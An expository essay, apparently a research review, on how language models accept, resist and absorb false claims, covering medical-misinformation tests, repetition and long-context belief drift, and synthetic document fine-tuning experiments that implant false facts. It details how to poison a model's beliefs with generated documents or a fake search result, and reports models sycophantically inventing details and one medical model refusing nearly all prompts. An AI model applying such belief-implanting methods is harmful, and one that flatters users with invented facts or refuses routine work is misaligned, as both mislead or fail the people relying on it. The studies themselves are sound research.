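Newer models, however, can firmly reject well-known falsehoods. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* tested models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on eleven vaccine myths. All consistently rejected the myths, even when the user posed as a convinced believer. Their answers to the believer were harder to read but no less accurate.

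The two results are compatible. Vaccine myths are among the most thoroughly debunked claims on the web, so a model should have a very low prior for them, and a user's conviction is weak evidence. A model may be much less certain of its first answer to an exam question about chemistry or law, so a confident argument can change that answer even if the model gives the argument no more weight than it would give a defense of a vaccine myth.

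### False advice in hospital notes and on Reddit

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, ran a much larger test of medical claims, published in The Lancet Digital Health in 2026. They used three kinds of material. Doctors inserted a single false recommendation into real hospital discharge notes, such as telling patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to drink cold milk. The team also collected health myths from Reddit, and physicians wrote 300 short clinical scenarios.

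According to Science-Based Medicine, the researchers used a neutral version of the question, in which they asked the model to review a recommendation and say whether anything in it was medically incorrect. In other versions they added one of ten kinds of faulty argument, such as the claim that a senior clinician with over 20 years of experience endorsed the recommendation.

Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* refers to nine models and more than a million prompts. Most other accounts give 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. These include a commentary from the Lancet, reproduced in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*. The table gives the main results, averaged across models.

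| Material | Wording of the question | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All | Neutral | 32% |
| Discharge notes | Neutral | 46% |
| Reddit | Neutral | 9% |
| All | A senior clinician endorses the claim | 35% |
| All | Ignoring the claim could have serious consequences | 34% |
| All | Many people support the claim | about 12% |

Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, concluded that how a claim is written affects these models' responses more than whether it is correct. The gap between discharge notes and Reddit posts seems to support him, and Science-Based Medicine presents it as a comparison of the same claims in two styles. But according to Mount Sinai, the notes contained newly fabricated recommendations, while the Reddit posts contained myths already in circulation. A model's training data may include many refutations of a popular myth but none of the advice about cold milk.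 The models also accepted few of the false claims in the 300 scenarios, though physicians had written those too. To isolate the effect of style, the researchers would have had to put the same claims into both formats.

Some of the gap is reasonable, even if style explains part of it. Doctors rarely put invented advice in discharge notes, so a recommendation in a note is better evidence than one on Reddit. Suppose a reader gives a piece of advice a 20 per cent chance of being sound before she knows where it came from. If the likelihood ratio is 20 for a hospital note and 2 for a forum post, she should raise that to 83 per cent for the note and 33 per cent for the post. She would accept the advice from one source and reject it from the other without being gullible. This defense is weaker for the models in the study, because the researchers had asked them to look for errors. A chatbot that summarizes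 a patient's notes usually gets no such warning, so it might do worse.

The results for wording are easier to interpret, because the researchers presented the same claims with and without each argument. A senior clinician's endorsement raised acceptance by less than three percentage points. Medical Brief gives the exact rate as 34.6 per cent and accurately calls the models "slightly more gullible", whereas Science-Based Medicine writes of an "authority trap". An honest endorsement by an experienced doctor should move a reader more than that. The models may have discounted the endorsement because anyone can type one into a prompt.

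Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports a much larger effect in the opposite direction. Acceptance fell by almost 20 points when the prompt mentioned that many people supported the claim. Although popular support is poor evidence for a medical claim, it rarely makes the claim less likely to be true. The models had probably learned that "many people say" often comes before a bad argument, and treated the phrase as a warning. That helped in this test, but it could also make them reject a true claim defended the same way.

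As the Lancet commentary notes, all the prompts contained fabricated information, so the acceptance rates don't measure how well models tell true claims from false ones. One medical model, MediPhi, accepted none of the false claims, but only because it refused to answer almost every prompt. When the researchers asked separately about faulty reasoning, some models found fallacies in up to 62 per cent of the neutral prompts, which suggests a general tendency to find fault.

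GPT-4o accepted 10.6 per cent of the false claims, while the small model Gemma-3-4B-it accepted up to 64 per cent. Models with extra medical training did worse than general ones, possibly because training on clinical text, most of which is correct, gives a model little practice at finding mistakes. The models had to accept or reject each claim outright, so the study can't distinguish a model that was confident in a false claim from one that accepted it but was unsure.

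### Repetition and argument

In a 2026 paper in Scientific Reports, Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona studied what happens when a user repeats a falsehood within one conversation. They wrote 100 false statements, such as that a square has five sides, and repeated some of them up to 50 times. According to Financial Express, GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the 100 statements at first, but accepted 18 after 50 repetitions.

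Under the updating rule, the repetitions should have had almost no effect. A user's first assertion may be some evidence that a claim is true, but if the user would keep repeating it whether or not it was true, each repetition has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence. A reader who mistook every repetition for a new, independent source with a ratio of 5 would go from 1 per cent confidence in the claim to 56 per cent after three repetitions and 97 per cent after five.

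GPT-3.5 was much less prone to this mistake and still had not accepted most of the statements after 50 rounds. Its drift resembles the illusory truth effect in people, but it was less steady. In 34 of 100 sequences, GPT-3.5 rejected a statement, accepted it and then rejected it again. We would expect fewer reversals if repetition had only made the statement seem steadily more familiar. Randomness in how the model picks each token could also produce this pattern.

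When false statements were repeated, the other models affirmed them less often, at rates from 12.3 per cent for GPT-3.5 down to about 0.08 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the researchers counted every answer to 100 statements repeated 50 times each, 0.08 per cent would be four answers out of 5,000.

All seven models are old. Kelley's *Study*, the university's announcement of the research, lists the other five as GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek-R1. The newest, DeepSeek-R1, came out in January 2025. The most striking figure, 18 acceptances out of 100, comes from GPT-3.5, a version of which OpenAI used to launch ChatGPT in 2022. That model was long out of date when the study appeared, so the figure is not a good estimate of how a chatbot would respond in late 2026.

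All seven models were more susceptible when the topic was obscure. The researchers infer that more training data on a subject makes a model more resistant to falsehoods about it. This fits the updating rule, under which a reader with a weak prior should change belief more in response to the same evidence.

Four of the models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, corrected all their false answers when the researchers showed them the answers again in new conversations, where they could judge each statement without the earlier repetitions. A person worn down by an hour of argument could not forget it and start again in this way.

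Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs’ Stated Belief?*, tried more sophisticated persuasion than repeating that a square has five sides. They used a range of strategies on six models over several turns, covering factual knowledge, medical questions and social bias. They sensibly call their subject "stated belief", because a model under pressure may say something that it would not rely on elsewhere. The Arizona team had a similar problem when they tried more argumentative prompts. DeepSeek-R1 seemed the easiest model to persuade, mostly because it often gave sarcastic answers that the researchers could not reliably interpret.

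### Long conversations and long documents

Most text that reaches a model wasn't written to persuade it of a particular falsehood. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether ordinary reading and discussion also change a model's views. They asked each model a set of questions, gave it a task, and asked the same questions again with the earlier material still in its context.

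In one part of the study, models debated moral dilemmas and whether to help with potentially unsafe requests. In another, they read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, or researched the same topics on the web, and answered 51 political survey questions. The table shows how often the models switched sides.

| Model | After debate | After reading | After web research |
|---|---|---|---|
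| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | 13.0% | 9.5% |

The debates and the reading involved different questions, so the table doesn't show that arguing with GPT-5 is four times as effective as giving it a book to read. The reading and research columns are easier to compare. Geng and colleagues suggest that research had less effect because the agents kept only short excerpts and summaries of what they found.

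Not all of these switches were in the direction of the text. GPT-5 changed 13.5 per cent of its political answers after reading, but its answers shifted by a net 7.2 percentage points towards conservative positions after conservative texts, and only 1.4 points towards progressive positions after progressive texts. Chance may also explain some switches, so the percentages in the table probably exaggerate the influence of the reading.

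The more of the conservative texts a model read, the further its answers usually shifted. With the progressive texts, a model usually shifted early or not at all. The models' initial answers were mostly progressive, which left more room to move in the conservative direction. Conversations can have an effect much sooner. In *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems*, models with assigned political personas talked to each other, and most drifted from their opinions after only a few messages.

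To test whether specific passages were changing a model's answers, Geng and colleagues deleted the sentences most closely related to each survey question. With conservative texts, Grok 4 switched sides in 90 per cent of cases both before and after they deleted the 200 most relevant sentences. They conclude that the shift came from the broader framing of the material and not from specific information about the topic.

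This would be troubling, because a model that changes its view on gun control without reading anything about gun control is not responding to evidence. But in the reverse test, where Grok 4 read only the ten most relevant sentences from the conservative texts, it still switched in 77 per cent of cases. With 50 sentences, it was back to 90 per cent. A few relevant sentences therefore seem to be nearly sufficient on their own. Geng and colleagues used three conservative texts and ten survey topics, or 30 cases, so the difference between 77 and 90 per cent is only four answers. DeepSeek V3.1 switched in only 17 per cent of cases before any deletions, too few for the deletions to reveal much.

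Changing a political or moral position also differs from accepting that a square has five sides. Someone who rethinks gun control after reading a long book may have found good arguments in it, and that wouldn't make her gullible. The experiment is better evidence that models' stated views are unstable than that models are too quick to believe false claims.

### Claims and people's beliefs about them

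A reader has to keep track of who believes a claim as well as whether it is true. "Mary believes that the council has closed the bridge" can be true even if the bridge is open. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tested 24 models on this distinction with 13,000 questions, in a study published in Nature Machine Intelligence. Nature Asia's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) divides the models into newer ones, released from May 2024 onwards, and older ones.

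Some of the questions asked whether a statement was true. The set included both true and false statements, so we can calculate discernment from the results.

| | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| True statements accepted | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| False statements accepted | 28.5% | 8.5% |
| Discernment | 56.3 points | 82.6 points |

The older models leaned towards answering "true" and misjudged false statements almost twice as often as true ones. The newer models misjudged both about equally often, so the typical newer model had no general bias towards "true" on these questions. This counts against Willison's remark that models believe anything people tell them, but no persuasive document or insistent user backed the statements.

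The models did worse when the user expressed a false belief in the first person. If someone tells a model that she believes a false claim and then asks whether she believes it, the correct answer is yes. The newer models were 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge such a false belief than a true one, and the older models 38.6 per cent less likely. The models tended to correct the claim instead. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*, Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School objects to this "premature fact check". He would want a system to register what he believed before checking it, if a check was appropriate.

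This failure is almost the opposite of gullibility, because the model answers from what it learned in training when asked what the user believes. It probably happens because companies train chatbots to correct their users' mistakes, and the models do so even unasked. The models don't seem to have a general inability to separate beliefs from facts. When the belief belonged to a third person, such as Mary, the newer models were only 1.6 per cent less accurate on false beliefs than on true ones.

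The third-person result is encouraging for chatbots that search the web, because a model that can separate what Mary believes from what is true should also be able to separate a web page's claims from what is true. But Suzgun and colleagues asked about the distinction directly, so their result doesn't show whether a model would make it without being asked.

### Belief, compliance and answering for the document

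A model that repeats a false claim from its context may believe it, or may be complying with the user or answering as the document's author would. The experiments mostly record the answer without showing which of these produced it.

When a model accepts a claim it has already identified as false, the most natural explanation is compliance. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes a test in which the user asks whether the film *Good Will Hunting* has a scene that refers to Adolf Hitler. Most chatbots correctly answer that it does not, but after a nudge from the user, many agree that it does and invent details of the scene. The researchers first have a model generate true and false statements about a film or book, then have it check them in a separate interaction, and finally challenge it with the false ones. Models often accept statements at the last stage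 that they had identified as false at the second (Stuff, 2026).

The models invented details that the user had never mentioned, so trust in the user can't be the whole explanation. Someone who trusted a friend's memory of the film over her own might say that she must have forgotten the scene, but she couldn't describe it. A model may still have started treating the scene as real and then filled in the details, as language models often do when they have little information about a subject.

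*When Helpfulness Backfires* provides clearer evidence of compliance. It tested models with requests that made no medical sense, using drugs that have both a brand name and a generic name. An example would be a request to write a warning telling people to stop taking Tylenol and switch to acetaminophen, which is the same drug. The models often complied even when they had the knowledge to see the flaw. Mass General Brigham, the hospital system that announced the results, reports that with changed prompts, GPT models refused 94 per cent of the requests to write misinformation and gave the right reason.

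The researchers also trained two models to reject 99 to 100 per cent of such requests, without making them refuse sensible ones or do worse on general and medical tests. At least for these requests, training can avoid the trade-off Willison feared between resisting falsehoods and being useful.

It is harder to tell when a model is answering as a document would. A model that has just read 80,000 words of conservative political writing may simply imitate it. *Playing with the dials of belief* describes a related tendency called *mirroring*, in which a model increasingly adopts its user's framing and language as their history grows. Something similar could explain why Grok 4 still shifted after Geng and colleagues deleted the relevant sentences, since the book's style and outlook remained in the model's context.

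Researchers can word their questions to discourage a model from answering within a story or on behalf of an author. In a study of GPT-3 that AIhub describes, researchers asked about more than 1,200 statements in four ways, including whether each was "true in the real world". That wording may also make the model more suspicious, because people seldom add "in the real world" unless they have doubts. Omar and colleagues asked whether a recommendation was medically correct, which makes it less plausible that the models were only reporting what the discharge note said.

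Geng and colleagues tested whether debates changed models' actions as well as their stated views. They gave the models tasks in which choosing one tool or option over another implied a position, such as booking a vegan restaurant. After debates, GPT-5 changed 40.6 per cent of these choices and 54.7 per cent of its stated views. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 40.0 per cent of its choices but only 24.9 per cent of its stated views. A model that was agreeing only to be polite would have less reason to change its actions. But Claude made those choices with the whole debate still in its context, and may have picked the options that seemed to fit the debate. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that neither measure necessarily matches what a model believes internally, and they leave examining its internal representations to later work.

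## Experiments that train models on false documents

A model with a false page in its context may repeat its claims only because the user seems to want that, or because it is writing as the page's author would. Researchers can make these explanations less likely by training a model on text that makes a false claim and then questioning it without the text. If the model still relies on the claim, the claim must come from its weights.

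*Synthetic document fine-tuning* trains a model further on generated documents that treat a chosen claim as true. Wang and colleagues described the method on Anthropic's research blog in April 2025. In October 2025, Slocum, Minder and colleagues examined how deeply models believe claims implanted this way, in *Believe It or Not: How Deeply Do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?* They hope developers could make AI safer by controlling what a model takes to be true, which would work only if the model used the claim instead of just reciting it.

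One false claim used in these experiments is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F. The usual temperature is 350°F, so a cake baked at 450°F would probably burn.

### From one claim to 40,000 documents

The process starts with several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true. They give background, supporting reasons and consequences, which answer questions that the claim alone would leave open. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, a reader would want to know whether the length of a year would change.

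A language model then lists types of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. It generates ideas for each type, then writes and revises the documents. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents for each claim, averaging about 500 tokens each. A full set cost roughly $80 to generate.

Training on false documents alone makes a model bring up the false claim too often. One model that had learned a false story about the drug Relyvrio mentioned it when a user asked about careers in healthcare policy. Slocum and colleagues reduced this problem by adding an equal number of ordinary web pages to the training data. They also put a short marker at the top of each false document, which taught the model to produce such documents mainly when it saw the marker.

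Finally, the model learns to predict the mixture token by token, as it did with text in its original training. Nobody instructs it to believe the documents. Slocum and colleagues mostly used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and trained each copy on a single false claim.

The researchers compared this training with two other ways of changing a model's answers. *Prompting* puts the claim in the instructions at the start of the context and leaves the weights unchanged. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the most effective one. *Direct editing* alters a small part of the weights that seems to link two things, such as France and Paris, so that the model links France with Rome instead. This method handles only short statements, so the researchers had to split each description into many of them.

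They tested 24 false claims, which they divided into four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Example | Why a model might resist it |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's original training | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing in its training contradicts the claim |
| Event before the end of that training | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Some of its training text contradicts the claim |
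| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | The claim conflicts with wider knowledge on closer inspection |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | The claim conflicts with basic knowledge |

The bottom grade, "egregious", covers a wide range of errors, including both the cake claim and the claim that honeybees defending their colony can break the sound barrier.

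### Using the claim

Slocum and colleagues measure belief depth by checking whether the model uses a claim in related tasks, whether it sticks to the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity for the claim resembles its activity for true statements.

A model that had only memorized a sentence about cakes could still answer a direct question about their baking temperature. The researchers therefore set tasks in which the temperature mattered but was not the subject. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven or for a web page containing a recipe, to answer questions about heat safety in commercial bakeries, and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Running an oven at 450°F affects how long it lasts, so a model that had absorbed the claim should budget for different repair costs.

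Claude 4 Sonnet classified each answer as fitting the false version of the facts, fitting the true version, or ambiguous. The researchers left out the ambiguous answers, so their results describe only the answers that fitted one version or the other.

Training usually led models to apply the false claims in these tasks, although it worked less well for egregiously false claims. One model that had learned the false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Models trained on false documents only in English gave false answers as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English.

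This wider use depended partly on the variety of the documents. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the 40,000 varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of the same description, models did about as well on direct questions but used the claim much less in tasks only distantly related to it. It seems that paraphrases teach a model the claim, and that varied documents such as recipes, textbooks and news reports also teach it where the claim is relevant.

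Direct editing mostly failed on the indirect tasks, but prompting did about as well as training. Success on these tasks therefore doesn't show whether a model believes a claim or only accepts it. A model prompted with a description of a world where ovens are very hot can plan a bakery for that world without believing the description.

### Keeping to the claim under challenge

Challenging the models produced a clearer difference. Slocum and colleagues told the models they had recently learned something false and should answer from common sense, asked them to find errors in a text that repeated the claim, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against them for four turns.

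Prompted models often abandoned a false claim, while most trained models kept it. One such claim was that in August 2022 Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion rights from the state constitution, when in fact they rejected it. When the researchers told both models to doubt what they had learned, the prompted model gave the correct result, but the trained model still answered that the amendment had passed by 52 to 48 per cent.

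Trained models sometimes tried to persuade their opponent of the claim. When the researchers pointed out a contradictory fact, the models often replied that the matter required a "nuanced understanding" and accepted both the fact and the claim. Models in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) that had learned to take facts from a tag in the prompt conceded more easily in long arguments.

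Training instilled egregious claims less firmly. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, yet recognized it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. If belief is a pattern of behavior, this model had only part of the pattern. Saying simply that the model believed the law, or that it didn't, would be misleading.

A trained model might also have learned to play a character who holds the false view. Slocum and colleagues tested this by telling an ordinary copy of the model to pretend that a claim was true. It gave the false answer to straightforward questions, but much less often when asked to examine its reasoning. The researchers also created situations in which a false answer would cause real harm. For subtle falsehoods and false past events, the pretending model dropped the claim far more often than the trained one did.

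This makes pretence a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers have to identify an implanted belief with essentially the same tests they would use for a model's other beliefs. Those tests are still open to the objection that the model is playing a role or would answer differently in another context.

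### One contradictory page

Trained models relied on the false claim much less when the contradiction came from a search result. Slocum and colleagues showed this by making it appear that the model had searched the web and found a detailed account of the true facts.

A detailed page about the real facts deserves some weight, so this looks like good judgment, but the same method also worked in reverse. An untrained model often adopted the false facts when its apparent search returned a detailed account of them, even though it had known the correct answer. For most kinds of claim, the false page moved the untrained model about as far as the true page moved the trained one.

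Slocum and colleagues also found that models responded more to a supposed web result than to the same material in their instructions or from a user. A model could therefore abandon a claim after one apparent search, even if the claim had survived training on 40,000 documents and a four-turn argument. The experiment doesn't show how a model would handle an ordinary search, because the page gave a complete and detailed account and no other page contradicted it.

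### Longer reasoning

If a model absorbs a false claim because it doesn't examine it, more reasoning might help. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason before it answers, on six false claims. They tried asking for up to 30 steps of reasoning, asking for increasingly rigorous analysis, telling the model to think for periods from five seconds to a full working day, and forcing it to produce an exact number of reasoning tokens. Each time, they told it to consider whether its knowledge was reliable and consistent with other facts.

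None of these methods consistently reduced Qwen's reliance on the false claims. In one answer about cakes, Qwen wrote that people commonly recommend 350°F, compared that with 450°F, and still chose the higher temperature. It switched between the true and false answers partway through its reasoning in at most about 10 per cent of cases, and some of those switches were from true to false.

More reasoning helps only if it turns up a reason to doubt the claim. A model that already recalls both temperatures may just produce more reasons for the one it favors. Slocum and colleagues suggest that models get little practice at questioning their own firmly held beliefs because companies train them to reason about problems.

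The researchers stopped at 1,200 tokens, which is under a thousand words, because the model began repeating itself. A model that could make good use of much longer reasoning, or could test its answer with a calculation, might do better. Across several model families with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), larger models accepted the false claims at least as readily as smaller ones. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the trend may not continue in the newest ones.

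### Reading the model's internal activity

Slocum and colleagues then used probes to check how the models represented the false claims. They trained a standard truth probe on 200 true and false statements unrelated to the implanted claims, such as one about whether a particular airline was a company. They then applied it to pairs of answers, such as 450°F and 350°F for the cake question.

After training on false documents, the probe usually marked the false answer as true and the true answer as false, except for the most egregious claims. We would not expect this from a model that had only learned to write the words "450°F". But prompting had a similar effect on the probe, even though prompted models readily gave up the claims when challenged, so the probe's result alone can't establish a lasting belief. The probe was also less reliable when the researchers presented the statements as conversations,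 because it marked many of the false claims as true even in the original model.

In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any consistent internal difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements. They trained one smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and added to the test 20 subjects that they had not trained it on. For each of the 60 subjects, they trained a new probe to separate true from false statements on the other 59, then tested it on that subject.

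This *adversarial probe* detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all of the claims about events after the model's original training and three of the five about earlier events. This kind of probe could not distinguish the most plausible falsehoods from true statements.

The probe may have detected surprise rather than disbelief in the claims it did catch. The generated documents used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web text does, so a model might represent the cake temperature as both true and surprising. In the same way, you might remember that a fact came from a strange book and still believe it.

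Slocum and colleagues tried to rule out such clues by including true claims implanted in the same way. A probe that detected only the generated style would have failed to separate these from the false ones. When they left the implanted true claims out of the probe's training, it detected more of the false claims about past events, which suggests that implanting claims leaves a trace of its own. They also found that some of the features the adversarial probe relied on concerned falsehood, but others concerned hypothetical situations or how normal something was.

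Neither probe shows that the model used the representation when it gave advice, so the results leave Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition untested.

### How much false text it takes

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. The false belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 million to 5 million tokens. By 10,000 documents, models usually gave the false answer to direct questions about subtle falsehoods and past events. For egregious claims, their answers kept shifting as the number of documents increased.

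The updating rule used for a single page helps explain why less plausible claims need more text. Suppose that each document multiplies the odds of a claim by the same small factor r. If the claim starts at odds of o, the number of documents needed to make it as likely as not is

n = ln(1/o) / ln(r).

If r is 1.001, a claim that starts with a 1 per cent chance of being true needs about 4,600 documents, and one that starts at one in a million needs about 13,800. The value of r is invented, and training doesn't literally follow this rule, but the experiments showed a similar pattern. The probability that the original model gave to the false answer was a fairly good predictor of how well the training would work. The model's own rating of the claim's plausibility was a weaker predictor.

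The model's response is also mistaken under this rule, because all 40,000 documents came from one invented description and are no more independent of each other than a user's repetitions of a claim in a conversation.

Training a model repeatedly on the same documents was often nearly as effective as training it on new ones. Slocum and colleagues kept the total amount of training constant but used fewer distinct documents, so the model saw each one several times. This made little difference for the more plausible claims. But for an egregious claim about programmers' comments, cutting the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000 reduced the rate of false answers from 80 to 50 per cent.

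### Warnings and credible sources

Slocum and colleagues labeled every document at the top as synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, they also identified the false parts. Both warnings weakened the egregious beliefs but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. If the model had weighed the documents as evidence during training, such clear warnings should have stopped it from absorbing the claims.

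When the researchers showed the model such a document and asked whether it was trustworthy, the model easily recognized that it was not. So the model could use the warning when the document was in its context. It is less clear whether it could do so during training, because it only had to predict the next token and was never asked to assess the document. Calling the model gullible for ignoring the warning assumes that it had an opportunity to use it.

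A different instruction did prevent the false beliefs. The researchers trained the model on example conversations instead of documents, and in each one told it that the facts were false but that it must pretend they were true. When they removed the instruction after training, the model no longer gave the false answers. Slocum and colleagues think the training changed how the model played a role but not how it ordinarily answered. Labeling a claim as false was therefore less effective than having the model state the claim as a pretense.

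They also tested whether a model learns more from documents that cite respectable sources. They rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none at all. These changes made no clear difference, but replacing technical language with plain language somewhat reduced belief on some tests.

The plain-language versions were often also more generic, so the results don't establish that models trust jargon. The reduction was also clearest in a test that asked the model to choose between detailed true and false accounts written in technical language. Documents in the same language may have prepared it better for that test. In a separate comparison, documents worked better when they stated the claim clearly and were consistent with the invented description, while making them more realistic mattered much less.

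### Learning which source to trust

These results seem to conflict with those of another experiment. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) found that a model could learn to absorb more from a source that had proved reliable. The sources were two meaningless strings of letters, or *tags*. The model had no prior information about either tag, so any preference had to come from the experiment.

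In the first stage, the researchers fine-tuned Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on question-answer pairs and short definitions. Each definition contained a tag, an invented name and the famous person that the name stood for. Definitions with the reliable tag agreed with the answers, so if "xyz" was defined as Cleopatra, xyz was a queen in the answers. Definitions with the unreliable tag conflicted with the answers. For example, "abc" might be defined as Socrates, while in the answers abc had lived in the UK.

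In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new names, each marked with one of the tags. This stage had no questions or answers, so only the tag could suggest whether a definition was right. When the researchers then asked the model about the new names, its answers fitted a definition more often if that definition had carried the reliable tag.

The effect was small, but it persisted across 20 runs with different names and tags. It also appeared in other language models, and was stronger in larger Pythia models. The preference weakened when the researchers made the tags less accurate, and disappeared when the tags did not indicate which definitions were right.

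On questions that directly asked whom a name stood for, the model did better with definitions that carried a new tag than with those that carried the reliable one. We would expect the opposite if it had learned to trust the reliable tag. Perhaps it mainly learned to discount the unreliable tag, but that doesn't explain why it did best with the new tag, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this either.

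They also can't fully explain how the preference arises. The first stage may leave the weights in a state where learning a definition with the reliable tag improves the related answers more than learning one with the unreliable tag. They measured the changes that each kind of text would make to the weights and found some support for this. If so, the model would not need to judge the source as a separate step, because the tag would already affect how much it learned.

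Berglund and colleagues found a similar preference in an earlier experiment, reported in *Taken out of context* (2023). They fine-tuned models on conflicting descriptions of chatbots from two sources called TechNews and BusinessNews. The training data also contained descriptions without a source, which matched TechNews in 75, 90 or 100 per cent of cases, depending on the version. The models learned to give the answer from the more reliable source.

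This finding and that of Slocum and colleagues could both be true, because the experiments differed in how much the source helped the models predict text. Krasheninnikov's and Berglund's teams trained models on data in which one source was right more often than the other, so the source helped predict the rest of the text. In the cake documents, every source gave the temperature as 450°F, so a model could predict them equally well whether it had learned the claim from a famous cooking school or from no particular source.

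The amount of text may also have hidden a small preference for credible sources. Suppose that each document from a credible source multiplies the odds of a claim by 1.001, and each one from an obscure source by 1.0005. A claim that starts at 1 per cent would become as likely as not after about 4,600 credible documents or 9,200 obscure ones. After 40,000 of either, the model would give the claim a probability close to 100 per cent. The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, though, because the plain-language documents did produce a measurable difference on the harder tests, and citing credible people and institutions could have produced one too.

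Language models seem to treat some sources as more credible than others. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models given conflicting information in their context consistently preferred sources with a better reputation. But models may not compare sources in the same way when training changes their weights. A more direct test would train models on realistic articles from two outlets, give one outlet a record of accuracy, and then measure how many further articles from each it took to implant the same false claim.

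### Comparison with human learning

The students who read facts about glarks needed far less repetition than these models, since a single quick reading of a false sentence made them more likely to accept it. A person reading at a normal speed would need roughly 50 to 250 hours to get through 2,000 to 10,000 of the cake documents. If that person then believed that cakes should be baked at 450°F, we would probably blame the documents more than the person's credulity.

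However, the students were learning about an imaginary animal, while the model had to replace something it already knew. The students' errors also rose only modestly, whereas the trained models applied the claims widely and defended them. We therefore can't tell from these studies whether a person or a model learns more from a single false article.

Both the training experiments and Wegner's study of invented test scores show that a false claim can have an effect despite a warning. The pretending experiment counts against a strict Spinozan account of models, in which learning a claim includes believing it, though the other results may seem to support such an account. The model in the pretending experiment was trained on the same false claims, but they didn't show up in its ordinary answers.

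People can also stop to judge a claim as they read, which protected the students from false sentences about glarks, but ordinary training gives a model no chance to do this. A person who doubted the cake temperature could also test it by baking a cake, and she would learn more from the result than from another thousand articles.

It is hard to say how much false text on the web would produce similar beliefs. Slocum and colleagues' documents supported the implanted claim clearly and consistently, and made up half of the model's additional training data. On the web, a false claim often appears alongside corrections, jokes and competing versions, and makes up a tiny part of a model's original training data. The main experiments also implanted one isolated claim at a time, so they don't show how easily a model would absorb a whole political outlook or a set of values.

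The timing was also unusual, because Llama had learned about cakes from ordinary text before it saw the false documents. A model that encountered both the correct and the false temperatures during its original training might learn that people disagree about cakes, or it might learn which kinds of pages tend to be wrong.

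## Tests of whether a model's choices and internal activity show belief

Slocum and colleagues tested implanted claims by checking whether a model used them in related tasks, such as budgeting for a bakery. Researchers can apply the same idea to views that nobody implanted. If a chatbot has a view about whether a footbridge is closed, that view should affect both the odds of closure it gives and the route it recommends. Smolin and Wilder built a statistical test on this principle. They followed the interpretationist idea that a system's beliefs are those that best predict what it does.

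### Predicting a model's choices from one number

Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read the materials from a social science experiment and predicted which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

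Smolin and Wilder asked the model 16 separate questions about each case. Three were about how likely something was, and the other 13 called for a decision. They gave the model no rule for one decision, such as whether to screen the patient for kidney disease. For the other 12, they gave it a rule, which they worded in three ways.

| Wording | Example for a kidney patient |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3% |
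| Cost of mistakes | Missing a patient with the disease is twice as costly as screening one without it |
| Bet | Gain 2 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 point if not |

A bet that gains 2 points or loses 1 is worth taking when the chance of winning is above one third, and the other two rules have the same cut-off. A model with a settled view of the patient should therefore make the same choice under all three. The remaining nine decisions used the same wordings with cut-offs of 20, 10 and 5 per cent.

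Smolin and Wilder suppose that a single hidden number, z, lies behind all 16 answers. It runs from 0 to 1, and they interpret it as the model's credence, for example that the patient has the disease. They can't observe z directly, so they estimate it from some of the answers and use it to predict the rest. For decisions with a rule, they use the formula

logit Pr(act) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)].

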